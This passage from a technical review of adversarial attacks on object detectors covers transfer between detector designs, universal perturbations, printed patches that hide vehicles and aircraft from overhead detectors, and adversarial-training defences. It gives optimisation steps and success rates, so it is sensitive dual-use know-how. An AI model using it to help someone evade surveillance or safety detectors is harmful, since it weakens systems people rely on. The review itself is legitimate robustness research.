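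There is better evidence that the backbone affects transfer, though it isn't consistent. In the driving experiment by Chen and colleagues, perturbations made on Faster R-CNN did less damage to Swin detectors than to ResNet ones. Mei and colleagues ran five whole-image attacks against 19 convolutional and four transformer classifiers that identify the type of scene in aerial photographs. The perturbations transferred poorly between the two groups in both directions. Classifiers have no detection head, so the backbone is the most plausible cause there.

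Yet OSFD worked easily against Swin on ground-level photographs, as did CBA on model aircraft. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, perturbations generated on YOLOv8x succeeded almost as often against a Swin detector as against Faster R-CNN. Changing the backbone seems to make transfer harder for some attacks without stopping the strongest ones.

Attention alone does not seem to protect a detector. DETR uses attention throughout its head, yet it resisted OSFD less well than such protection would predict, and the attack by Jayasundara and colleagues directly targets that attention. Attention in the backbone may act differently because it changes the features themselves. Results for Swin-T and YOLOv12n give some support to that idea, but neither comparison isolates attention from the rest of the design.

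Researchers designed and tuned most of these attacks on convolutional detectors. Winter and colleagues note that the code for CAA, EBAD and OSFD relies on old software that doesn't include DINO, so attackers have rarely been able to use DINO as a surrogate. Switching OSFD's surrogate from Faster R-CNN to Mask R-CNN with Swin raised DINO's loss from 15.4% to 40.2%. A surrogate closer to DINO might raise it further.

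A simpler explanation may be that more accurate detectors are harder to attack. Mask R-CNN with Swin, YOLOX and DINO had the three highest clean scores in Winter and colleagues' benchmark and were also the three most resistant to CAA and EBAD, in the same order. Seven detectors are far too few to establish a rule, and DETR was less resistant than FCOS despite a slightly higher clean score. But accuracy, model size, age and architecture all differ between Faster R-CNN and DINO, so it would be a mistake to credit the whole difference in resistance to transformers.

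Testing OSFD on two more victim models, DINO with ResNet-50 and Mask R-CNN with Swin-L, would make the DINO result much easier to interpret. If OSFD sharply reduced the first model's accuracy but had little effect on the second's, the large Swin backbone would be responsible for DINO's resistance. If it sharply reduced both, the resistance would have to come from the combination of DINO and Swin-L.

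### Gaps in the overhead evidence

The two experiments on overhead detectors don't overlap. Mei and colleagues tested patches on a Swin backbone, using model aircraft, while Li and colleagues tested whole-image perturbations on a transformer head, using DOTA. Neither experiment shows what a patch does to AO2-DETR or what a feature attack like OSFD does to an overhead Swin detector, and neither includes a detector like DINO, with transformers in both the backbone and the head.

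There is also a gap in the evidence on vehicles and ships. The patch experiment used only aircraft, and Li and colleagues report mAP over all of DOTA's classes together, which could hide very different results for small vehicles and large sports fields. Object size may matter more for some transformer detectors than for others. In the original DETR's coarse feature map, a small car fills less than one position, so a perturbation on the car would mix with one on the surrounding road before the encoder compared positions. Swin's early feature maps are finer, so the car covers several positions at first.

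Crowding could weaken or strengthen an attack on a transformer detector. Attention lets the detector draw on information from other parts of the scene, so a row of clearly visible aircraft might help it recognise the one under attack. But the same connections could spread the damage from one patch to neighbouring aircraft. Existing tests report averages over all objects, which can't distinguish these effects. A simple test could measure them by placing a patch on one aircraft in a row and recording the detector's confidence in each of the others.

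## Can one perturbation work on every image and every detector?

Researchers use "universal" in two ways. Some mean a single perturbation that works on many images, which an attacker can prepare in advance because it doesn't depend on the image. Others mean perturbations that work on many models, which is the same as transfer.

A perturbation can work across many images without working across detectors, and vice versa. One fixed pattern might hide ships from the surrogate detector in thousands of images but have no effect on a different detector. A perturbation tailored to one image of a harbour might fool ten detectors on that image and do nothing on another image. Showing both properties requires testing the perturbation on new images and on new detectors.

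### Optimising over many images

To build a perturbation that works across images, the attacker collects N training images and looks for the single δ that raises the average loss the most:

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ + δ, θ, yᵢ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The only change from the ordinary attack is that the same δ appears in every term. A simple version of the algorithm has five steps:

1. Set δ to zero everywhere.
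2. Add δ to a small batch of training images and run the surrogate on them.
3. Calculate how the batch's average loss changes with each value in δ.
4. Move δ a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and cut back any value that exceeds ε.
5. Repeat with the next batch, going through the training set many times, then test δ on images that played no part in the optimisation.

The averaging in the third step makes universal perturbations weaker than tailored ones, because only changes that worsen detection on many images can build up. Suppose the gradients for one pixel value are 3, 2, −1 and −2 on four images. Their average is 0.5, so the algorithm raises the value, although this slightly helps the detector on two of the images.

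Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, used synthetic drone images to measure how much weaker a patch becomes when it has to work on every image. They attacked a segmentation network, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. A patch optimised for a single image erased 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area that the patch covered. A patch of the same size that had to work on every vehicle erased only 6.5% on the same 24 images. Overfitting to the training vehicles doesn't explain the gap, because another universal patch did almost as little on its own training images (3.3%) as on new ones (2.2%). The gap could be different for a detector, since a detector may lose a box without losing most of the object's pixels.

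### Suppressing detections with U-DOS

Early universal perturbations targeted classifiers, where changing one label is enough. A detector can report dozens of objects in an image, and the attacker has to suppress all of them. *Universal adversarial perturbations against object detection* (Li, Zhang and Huang, 2021) introduced an algorithm for this, Universal Dense Object Suppression (U-DOS). *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Teli and Oh, 2021) tested a simplified version on ground-level COCO photographs.

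Let v be the universal perturbation so far. For each image xᵢ, U-DOS looks for a correction vᵢ that lowers the total confidence of everything the detector still finds:

F = Σᵣ P(r | xᵢ + v + vᵢ)

Here r runs over the current detections, and P is the probability of each detection's most likely class. If the detector reports three cars with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, F is 2.4. The correction starts at zero, and gradient descent reduces F plus a penalty on the size of v + vᵢ. The algorithm then updates v with the correction, keeps v within the budget and moves on to the next image.

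The original U-DOS also raises the probability of "background". Teli and Oh removed that term because not all detectors have a background class. The change makes the method easier to apply to other detectors, but they tested their version only on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone.

Teli and Oh built a separate perturbation for each of five categories, with a budget of 10. As the allowed size of the perturbation grew, people were the hardest to hide, followed by cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs. At a strength they describe as imperceptible, the perturbations hid every category except people in most of the images. The ranking is less certain than that result, because when they varied the number of passes through the images instead of the size, stop signs went from easiest to second hardest to hide on one of their two measures.

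They took all their images from the COCO training set, which the detector was trained on, and kept only those where it found at least one object of the right category, so that its ordinary misses wouldn't count as successes for the attack. But they don't describe testing the perturbations on separate images, so their results may overstate how well the perturbations work on new ones.

Two other papers, neither about overhead images, suggest that universal noise can also transfer between detectors. *G-UAP* (Wu, Huang and Gao, 2019) attacks detectors that use region proposals and reports transfer in tests with three detectors and two datasets. *Towards cross-task universal perturbation against black-box object detectors in autonomous driving* trains a network to generate the noise and reports transfer across models, datasets and tasks.

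### "Universal" attacks on overhead images

Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, use "universal" to mean that an attack works across models. Their method, Mixup-Attack, takes five steps to compute a separate perturbation for each image. They published the altered images as a dataset called UAE-RS so that other researchers could test their models on them.

Mixup-Attack averages ten training images from different classes into a blurred composite, while a variant, Mixcut-Attack, stacks strips from the ten images. Both then change the target image until its features in an early layer of the surrogate resemble those of the composite. Xu and Ghamisi chose an early layer because networks with different designs often produce similar features there. FFA's attack on overhead detectors uses much the same idea.

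On AID, a set of Google Earth images in 30 scene classes, Mixcut-Attack built on ResNet18 fooled eight other classifiers 85% of the time on average, compared with 64% for an iterative version of FGSM. Some of the improvement came from momentum, which the FGSM attack didn't use. Against one of the eight, Inception-v3, Mixup-Attack's feature loss raised success from 56.4% to 64.5%, and momentum raised it to 77.0%. On UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs, the feature loss had a larger effect, raising success from 31.7% to 64.6%, and momentum added only about six points.

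Xu and Ghamisi also attacked segmentation networks. With FCN-8s as the surrogate, Mixup-Attack had success rates of 52% to 72% against eight other networks on aerial images of Vaihingen in Germany, and 26% to 53% on satellite images of Zurich. These rates probably include pixels that the networks get wrong without any attack. On the Vaihingen images, for example, FGSM's success rate against FCN-32s was between 24% and 25% whichever of four surrogates it used. The study did not test object detectors.

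Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images*, made one perturbation for all images. They trained an encoder-decoder, a network that compresses its input and then expands it, to turn random noise into a perturbation. They added its output to overhead images and adjusted the network to increase a classifier's errors. They then strengthened the perturbation in the regions that mattered most to the classifier across the training set, and weakened it elsewhere.

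The images came from PatternNet, which has 38 classes of overhead scenes. Wang and colleagues used 50 images per class for training, with a budget of 10, and 9,158 others for testing. The table shows the percentage of test images that each classifier got wrong.

| Perturbation built on | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet34 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| VGG19 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
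| ResNet34 | 76.1 | 72.3 | 96.3 | 86.3 |
| ResNet101 | 84.2 | 81.7 | 91.1 | 97.1 |

A single perturbation therefore worked on most images and, to a large extent, on other classifiers. The four networks come from only two families and were trained on the same dataset, which probably helped the perturbation transfer. There is no control with random noise, and the two VGG networks already misclassified 5% to 6% of clean images, but ordinary errors can't account for rates this high.

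With the perturbation, VGG19 also put more than 88% of the test images into three of the 38 classes. The classifier seems to respond to strong features in the noise instead of the real scene. In a detector, such features might produce false objects without hiding the real ones, so success against classifiers is weak evidence that the same noise could hide aircraft or ships.

### The missing test

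No one appears to have published a test of universal whole-image noise on an overhead object detector. Research on overhead images has focused on classification, including the universal attacks on radar target recognition that Mei and colleagues list in their survey. U-DOS and similar methods target detectors, but they were tested on other kinds of images.

A perturbation that works across COCO photographs may not work across overhead images, where one fixed pattern might have to suppress hundreds of small objects wherever they appear. Tiling adds another difficulty. If an attacker covers a large scene by repeating a pattern 1,024 pixels wide, and the operator starts a new tile every 824 pixels, each tile contains the pattern at a different offset. This might not matter much, because convolutional networks respond in similar ways to shifted patterns, but nobody seems to have measured the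 effect.

The experiment would be fairly simple and could use the three DOTA detectors from the LGP study (Oriented R-CNN, S²A-Net and AO2-DETR), which cover two-stage, one-stage and transformer heads. Researchers could optimise one δ for each detector on its training tiles, then add each δ to new tiles and run all three detectors on them. Random noise of the same budget would serve as a control. Shifting the tile borders would show how much the alignment between δ and the tiles matters.

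### Why attackers use patches instead

An attacker who can't edit the image file has to choose a pattern before anyone takes the picture. They don't know the exact light, camera angle or background, so the pattern has to work on many possible images. This is the same objective as for a universal perturbation, except that the limit is on the pattern's area instead of on how much each pixel changes. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes patches as a special kind of universal perturbation that people can print and place in a scene. The AP-PA and CBA aircraft patches also fit this description.

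Putting faint noise on the camera itself is hardly a practical alternative. *The Translucent Patch* (2020) describes a universal pattern for a camera lens, but it uses larger printed shapes because an attacker cannot accurately align individual pixels on a lens. The attack also requires access to the camera, for example through its supply chain, which is hard to get for a drone and harder for a satellite.

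Fine noise on the ground has a different problem, which is that the camera blurs it away. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many of a patch's printed cells fall within one image pixel as

ρ = Rg/s

where R is the number of cells across the patch, s is its width in metres, and g is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A patch 2 metres wide with 256 cells, seen at 5.6 centimetres per pixel, gives 256 × 0.056/2 = 7.2. Each pixel therefore averages about seven cells in each direction, and the whole patch is about 36 pixels wide. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, the same patch would be less than seven pixels wide.

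In simulated tests viewed from almost directly above, a printable patch defeated the segmentation network it was built on 69.1% of the time at distances of 19 to 30 metres, but only 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. A patch that works on low drone footage may therefore be useless against satellite images, even if the operator uses the same detector for both.

Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, restricted the resolution, area and colours of vehicle textures in attacks on three detector architectures. More practical modifications tended to be less effective.

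### Outdoor tests with one detector

A physical attack on an unfamiliar detector needs a patch that still works after being printed and photographed and that also transfers between detectors. A patch that meets one of these requirements may fail the other, and studies often test only one.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, ran one of the first outdoor tests of physical attacks on an aerial detector. They filmed cars in a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and cars in a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The detector was a YOLOv3 they had fine-tuned on overhead images of cars. One patch design was a large sheet on the car's roof, and the other was a set of strips on the ground around three sides of the car. They optimised both designs with full access to the detector, randomly varying the patch's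 size, angle, brightness and contrast.

In the digital test on the street images, the roof patch cut the cars' objectness scores by 71% on average and the ground strips cut them by 81%. Random patterns in the same positions cut them by 29% and 22%. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better than the strips. With the cars parked in sunlight, the grey car's score fell to 25% of its usual value with the roof patch and 43% with the strips, and the white car's score fell to 29% and 75%.

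The roof patches worked less consistently in the car park, where three cars kept 21%, 51% and 75% of their usual scores. Du and colleagues didn't film any cars with printed random patterns, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from covering the roof. Covering the roof could easily account for the smallest drop, 25%, since random roof patches had cut scores by 51% in the digital car park images.

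The study is also narrower than "universal" might suggest. Du and colleagues optimised each patch on images from the same street or car park where they later tested it, so they didn't test whether it would work in a new place. Their results show that a printed pattern can still work when photographed, but they tested only one detector, so the results provide no evidence about transfer between models.

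In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (June 2026) repeated the digital part with another YOLOv3 and added a version with strips on only two sides. The detector's mAP on clean images was 56.2%.

| Patch | Objectness reduction | Same, random pattern | mAP | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 72.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
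| Strips on three sides | 85.5% | 20.7% | 7.5% | 27.3% |
| Strips on two sides | 67.4% | 15.7% | 10.9% | 39.7% |

The three-sided pattern performed best on objectness, but the roof patch lowered mAP slightly more. A random roof patch lowered mAP from 56.2% to 20.0%, which is 72% of the drop caused by the optimised patch. Woo and Lee attribute the loss in accuracy mainly to the optimised patterns. Their objectness scores support this, but their mAP scores for the roof patch don't.

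The two measures also give conflicting results on training the patches with simulated rain, fog and snow. Woo and Lee conclude that it didn't help, because the weather-trained patches reduced objectness less. But they also produced a lower mAP in all six comparisons. An attacker wants the detector to miss the car, so the mAP result should count for at least as much as the objectness result.

Woo and Lee's outdoor results repeat those of Du and colleagues. Their table has the same eleven scores and cites Du and colleagues in its caption, and the numbers of video frames also match. The finding that roof patches hold up better outdoors than strips around the car therefore still comes from one experiment, in which two cars were tested with both designs. Woo and Lee offer the sensible explanation that a roof patch moves with the car, while small errors in placing the strips change the pattern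 around it. This may not apply to every pattern around an object, since CBA's printed backgrounds worked well on model aircraft. Woo and Lee acknowledge that they tested only one detector architecture, so their study provides no evidence about whether attacks transfer between detectors.

### A printer's real colours

Du and colleagues discouraged unprintable colours by penalising any that were far from a fixed list. In September 2026, Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours on a particular printer, scanned it and restricted the patch to the colours that the printer had produced. These were 46% less vivid on average than the colours on the original chart.

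Each patch was optimised on two surrogate models at once, RetinaNet and a segmentation network, and tested on synthetic drone images. A plain decal of the same size served as the control. The table shows how often each detector missed a vehicle it had found in the clean image.

| Detector | Plain decal | Optimised, standard colours | Optimised, measured colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (surrogate) | 3.4% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
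| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.3% | 4.1% |

This study tested other detectors, but it can't show much about transfer because the optimised patterns added less than two percentage points to the plain decal's effect even on RetinaNet, the detector used to optimise them. The weak effect probably came from the attack itself rather than from differences between detectors. The patches did more damage to some segmentation networks, including ones not used in the optimisation.

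Over three repeated runs, restricting the patch to the measured colours clearly strengthened the attack on three of six standard segmentation networks and clearly weakened it on two detectors, FCOS and YOLOv8n. Shrestha and colleagues first suspected that duller colours or a smaller palette pushed the optimiser towards patterns that still work when photographed. Tests of eleven more patches supported neither idea. Success rates on one network ranged from 3.5% to 13.6% across palettes with the same number of colours and similar brightness and vividness, but different hues. The particular hues evidently matter, though nobody knows why.

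The researchers put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each scene with and without the decal. RetinaNet still detected the vehicle with the decal in all 21 pairs that matched the simulated range of heights. The 95% upper limit on the true success rate is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or 13.3%. That is slightly above the 12.1% they report for near-overhead views in simulation, so the test can't show that printing weakened the patch. The only success came at closer range, outside those heights. RetinaNet was also one of the surrogates, so the test measured whether the patch still worked after being printed and photographed, not whether it transferred to another detector.

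Shrestha and colleagues cite two earlier studies as independent support for a gap between digital and physical results. One is by Woo and Lee, who took their outdoor scores from Du and colleagues. The other, from 2022, found that printed patches were much harder to use against overhead detectors than earlier work had suggested. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a success rate of 12.1% from zero would take about 100 usable pairs of photographs.

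Researchers can test a printed patch on many detectors with little more work than testing it on one, because they can run the same photographs through all of them. Mei and colleagues did this with their model aircraft. Du and colleagues released their code and data, and if the release includes the outdoor videos, someone could run newer detectors on them without printing anything.

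## Does adversarial training of one model stop attacks built on another?

Adversarial training, in which a detector learns from perturbed images, makes transferred attacks much weaker when they resemble the attacks used in training. It rarely stops them completely, and the protection can disappear when the attacker switches from faint noise to a patch, or from one kind of object to another. Almost all the evidence for this comes from ground-level photographs. The most detailed experiments on overhead images test a defence called ARMOR, which trains the detector on random patterns instead of adversarial ones.

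### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss small on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, θ, y) ]

E is the average over the training images, and Δ is the set of allowed perturbations, as before. For each batch of images, the trainer attacks the current detector, usually with several steps of PGD, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. This changes the detector, so the trainer has to build new perturbations for the next batch.

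The extra attack steps make training slow. FreeAT speeds it up by using each gradient calculation twice, once to update the perturbation and once to update the weights. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) found that FreeAT made detectors about as robust as full PGD training did, with a small fraction of the computation.

The trainer also has to choose which part of a detector's loss to maximise. One method, MTD, maximises the larger of the class error and the box error for each object. Another, CWAT, weights the errors so that common classes don't dominate. In Li, Chen and Hu's tests on PASCAL VOC photographs, with a perturbation budget of 8, neither clearly improved on maximising the whole loss. When they attacked Faster R-CNN's class loss, its mAP was 18.2% with MTD, 19.1% with CWAT and 19.0% with the plain method,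 compared with 0.1% without any defence.

The starting weights mattered much more. Earlier defences had started from a backbone pretrained on clean images. Li, Chen and Hu used a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained adversarially on ImageNet, and updated it at a tenth of the usual learning rate to preserve its robustness. With this backbone, the plain method's mAP under attack rose from 19.0% to 32.2%, and its clean mAP rose from 58.5% to 69.7%, still well below the undefended detector's 80.4%.

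The loss of clean accuracy could be a bigger problem for overhead detectors because most objects in overhead datasets are small. On COCO photographs, robust training lowered Faster R-CNN's AP on small objects from 24.3% to 15.0% before any attack, and an attack with a budget of 4 lowered it to 5.6%.

### A ceiling on transferred attacks

Suppose an attacker builds a perturbation δₜ on a surrogate and keeps it within the limits that define Δ. Then, for any victim,

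L(x + δₜ, θ, y) ≤ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, θ, y)

This holds whether or not the victim has had adversarial training, because the right-hand side is a maximum over perturbations that include δₜ. Adversarial training lowers that maximum.

For example, suppose a clean image has a loss of 0.5, and the worst allowed perturbation raises it to 9. A transferred perturbation might raise it to 6. If adversarial training lowers the worst case to 1.8, no perturbation within the same limits can raise the loss above 1.8, whichever surrogate it comes from. (These numbers are invented.)

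Adversarial training lowers the maximum loss that a perturbation can cause on the training images, but that maximum may be higher on new scenes. Researchers cannot calculate it exactly for a large detector, so they estimate it with a strong attack, which may miss the worst perturbation. The bound also applies to the loss rather than to mAP, so a perturbation that raises the total loss only slightly can still hide a ship if most of its effect falls on that ship.

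Attacks can also do plenty of damage below the ceiling. Li, Chen and Hu tested transfer between six adversarially trained detectors on COCO photographs, with a perturbation budget of 4. The table shows the results of attacks on one of the six, a detector with a DN-DETR transformer head and a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Perturbation built on | Surrogate's backbone | DN-DETR's mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 49.1 |
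| DN-DETR itself (white-box) | ResNet-50 | 27.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 33.9 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 34.0 |
| Another DN-DETR | ConvNeXt-T | 35.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | ConvNeXt-T | 35.8 |
| FCOS | ConvNeXt-T | 35.9 |

The robustly trained DN-DETR loses 21.4 points under the white-box attack and 13.2 to 15.2 under the transferred attacks, a transfer rate of 62% to 71%. Robust training weakened every attack (an undefended DN-DETR falls to 0.2% under the white-box attack), but most of the remaining damage transferred. Attacks built on surrogates with the victim's backbone transferred slightly better than those built on a surrogate with its head, consistent with earlier evidence that backbones matter for transfer.

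### When a transferred attack beats the white-box one

Researchers can also use the bound to check a defence. If a transferred perturbation raises the victim's loss more than a white-box perturbation with the same limits, the white-box attack did not find the worst case.

One possible reason is masked gradients. A defence can make the gradient tiny, noisy or misleading near each image without removing the perturbations that would fool the model. A white-box attacker who follows that gradient won't find them, but an attacker with an ordinary surrogate doesn't need the victim's gradient, so their perturbation may succeed.

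A defence could look very robust just because it pushed every confidence score towards 0 or 1, where the gradient almost vanishes. Many detectors calculate confidence by passing a raw score, the logit, through a sigmoid function. The slope of the sigmoid is s(1 − s), where s is the confidence, so it is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at 0.9999. An attacker can avoid the vanishing gradient by lowering the logit directly.

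A transferred attack can also beat a white-box attack without gradient masking if the white-box attack was poorly optimised. This is the likelier explanation in the model aircraft tests, where the CBA patch built on SSD beat the white-box patch on Faster R-CNN, which had no defence that could mask gradients. Repeating the white-box attack with more steps and several random starting points would help to distinguish poor optimisation from gradient masking.

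Step size can matter just as much. Li, Chen and Hu retested AARD, a defence that uses a separate network to tell clean images from perturbed ones. Its developers had reported a mAP of 41.5% for an SSD detector under a PGD attack with steps as large as the whole budget. With the same budget of 8 but steps a quarter as large, mAP fell to 0.7%, lower than the 1.3% of an SSD with no defence. The extra network detected only large perturbations, and an attack using several small steps could evade it.

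A model trained only on its own perturbations from FGSM, a weak attack that takes a single gradient step, can lower its training loss without becoming robust. It can instead distort its loss surface so that a single step no longer finds a harmful perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training for classifiers in 2017 to prevent this. Their method adds perturbations built on other, fixed models, which the model in training can't weaken by distorting its own gradients.

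Training a classifier on perturbations from a few fixed models was a direct attempt to stop transfer. But those perturbations aren't the worst case for the classifier being trained, so the training doesn't guarantee a low worst-case error. Researchers later tested new transfer attacks on classifiers trained this way, and attacks that used momentum and input transformations often fooled them. The method is now mainly of historical interest.

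### Attacks that the training didn't cover

The bound doesn't apply to perturbations outside Δ, which an attacker can produce most simply by using a larger budget. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 on photographs altered by EBAD, the mislabelling attack, with a budget of 10. The detector then scored 70.1% against EBAD at the same budget, 51.8% at 30 and 39.3% at 50. Training at 50 instead kept all three scores between 66.0% and 70.0%, but clean mAP fell from 75.4% to 68.7%.

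Changing the attack's goal has less predictable results. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained an SSD on PASCAL VOC photographs, using perturbations that attacked its class and box losses. They then gave white-box attackers five times the perturbation budget used in training. The budget limits the perturbation's overall length, and even the larger one allows a typical change of only about 2.5 per colour value on the 0–255 scale.

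The two kinds of attack used in training reduced mAP from 64.1% to 16.8% and 33.3%. Attacks with new goals reduced it to 32.6% (adding false objects), 33.1% (hiding objects) and 38.4% (mislabelling objects), so new goals were no harder to resist than those used in training. DAG, an older attack, did slightly more damage than any of these, reducing mAP to 15.1%.

Patches are a more serious gap, because they can change pixels far more than the noise used in most adversarial training. Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *PBCAT*, put patches into the min-max objective:

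min over θ of E[ max over δₚ of L(x + δₚ ⊙ M, θ, y) ], with ‖δₚ ⊙ M‖∞ ≤ γ

M is the patch's mask, and γ is much larger than an ordinary budget, at 64 on the 0–255 scale for Faster R-CNN. Each object had a 50% chance of receiving a patch at a random position inside its box, because a fixed position would have let the detector use the patch to locate the box. Each patch was divided into 64 squares, and only the half with the largest gradients was kept. Faint noise with a budget of 4 was also added across the whole image.

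They trained three detectors on COCO and tested how well they detected people, using photographs for the patch and rendered scenes for two adversarial clothing patterns. They rebuilt Thys and colleagues' patch with full access to each defended detector. The table gives AP in percent.

| Detector | Training | Thys patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
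| Faster R-CNN | Faint noise | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Faint noise | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | Faint noise | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Training on faint noise helped Faster R-CNN against every attack, but it made FCOS much more vulnerable to the adversarial patch and gave DN-DETR no protection against the adversarial clothing. Training a detector to resist faint noise may therefore not protect it against printed patterns.

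Training on patches alone wasn't enough either. Without the faint noise or the selection of squares, Faster R-CNN scored 35.4% against the Thys patch, slightly worse than with no defence. Li, Zhu and colleagues also found that doubling the size of the training patches weakened the defence, perhaps because large patches destroyed too much information about the object.

The main tests of PBCAT are white-box, which makes them harder than a transfer test. The PBCAT paper also reports that two transferred patch attacks almost completely failed. However, the test patches and clothing could change pixels by more than the training bound of 64, so PBCAT's success against them comes from generalisation.

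A defence can fail to generalise even from one object to another. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a YOLO detector on stop signs with adversarial patches, then tested it with a transfer attack, using patches built on the undefended version of the same detector. The images were COCO photographs and the team's own road scenes, with the patches added digitally.

| Patched object | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, trained on stop signs |
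|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 38%–85% | 9%–19% |
| Traffic light | 44%–73% | 23%–48% |
| Car | 87%–91% | 50%–61% |
| Person | 59%–69% | 65%–68% |

The adversarial training worked well for stop signs but did almost nothing for people. Similarly, a detector hardened using patched aircraft may not resist patches on ships.

### Training on a mixture of attacks

Training on several attacks may protect a detector against attacks that training on one does not. Winter and colleagues tested this with YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN detectors trained on COCO. They fine-tuned the detectors on attacked PASCAL VOC photographs and tested them on other attacked photographs from the same dataset. They combined OSFD, which distorts features and causes many kinds of error, with EBAD, which changes labels. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP in percent, with EBAD at a budget of 50 and CAA's step limit at 30.

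| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 23.3 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 57.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 69.8 |

Training on the mixture of attacks gave the best overall protection. The resulting detector came within about a point of the better single-attack detector on both EBAD and OSFD, and it beat both single-attack detectors on CAA, which neither had been trained on. The pattern was similar for Faster R-CNN, which scored 33.7% against OSFD when trained on EBAD alone and 65.8% when trained on the mixture.

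Adding clean images to the training set reduced robustness much more than it improved performance on clean images. When only a quarter of the images came from CAA and the rest were clean, YOLOv3 gained 2 points of clean mAP over training on CAA alone, but its score against OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0%.

The last column of the table gives scores on attacks built on an unseen surrogate. The OSFD training images came from YOLOv3 alone, yet the detector scored 69.8% on OSFD images built on Faster R-CNN, compared with 23.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. In the reverse test, Faster R-CNN trained on its own OSFD images scored 65.1% on those from YOLOv3, compared with 6.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Adversarial training can therefore protect a detector from perturbations built on a model not used in the training, at least when the training included the same attack method.

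There is also some evidence on the harder case, where both the surrogate and the attack method are new. Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on PhantomSponges, a universal perturbation built on YOLOv3 that fills images with false detections. The detector scored 45.2% against OSFD attacks built on Faster R-CNN, about twice its score after ordinary fine-tuning but far below its score after training on OSFD.

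These experiments don't show how the defended detectors would fare against an attacker who knows about the defence. Winter and colleagues apparently built the attacks on the original detectors and didn't rebuild them after the fine-tuning. They also trained on attacked images prepared in advance, whereas the min-max objective requires new perturbations as the detector changes. This training may have taught the detectors to recognise patterns typical of OSFD and EBAD. The OSFD-trained YOLOv3 even scored slightly higher on images altered by a mild version of CAA (73.9%) than on clean ones (73.5%).

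Ordinary fine-tuning, without attacked images, raised YOLOv3's score against EBAD at a budget of 10 from 22.0% to 48.7%. Winter and colleagues attribute this to a better match between the training and test photographs. Another possible reason is that the perturbations were tailored to the old weights, which fine-tuning changed. YOLOv3's score rose only from 6.6% to 8.3% against OSFD, which transfers well between detectors. Studies of adversarial training should therefore compare it with ordinary fine-tuning as well as with the original detector.

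### Adversarial training on overhead images

In *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*, Ci, Liu and colleagues (2025) train detectors on perturbations that attack the class, box and confidence losses together. Their method also balances robustness across object classes. They report large gains in mAP under PGD attacks on PASCAL VOC and on DIOR, an overhead dataset, while accuracy on clean images stayed high.

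They also report better resistance to black-box attacks, but their abstract names no surrogates, so it doesn't establish that the defence works against a surrogate that was absent from training. Li, Chen and Hu found that MTD and CWAT, which use similar ideas, did no better on photographs than plain adversarial training, which is a reason for some caution about the method itself. Class balancing might matter more in overhead images, though, where small vehicles can vastly outnumber other objects.

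*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, partly because labelled overhead images are scarce. The team fine-tuned a YOLOv3 already trained on COWC, an overhead dataset of cars, using 780 images from the street footage of Du and colleagues with simulated weather added. They tested it on 63 others. They also tried adversarial fine-tuning, but it was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting, so they left it out of their tables. A robust backbone might have helped, but the one Li, Chen and Hu used, a ResNet-50, wouldn't fit into YOLOv3.

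ARMOR's training has three phases:

1. Fine-tune the detector on ordinary images.
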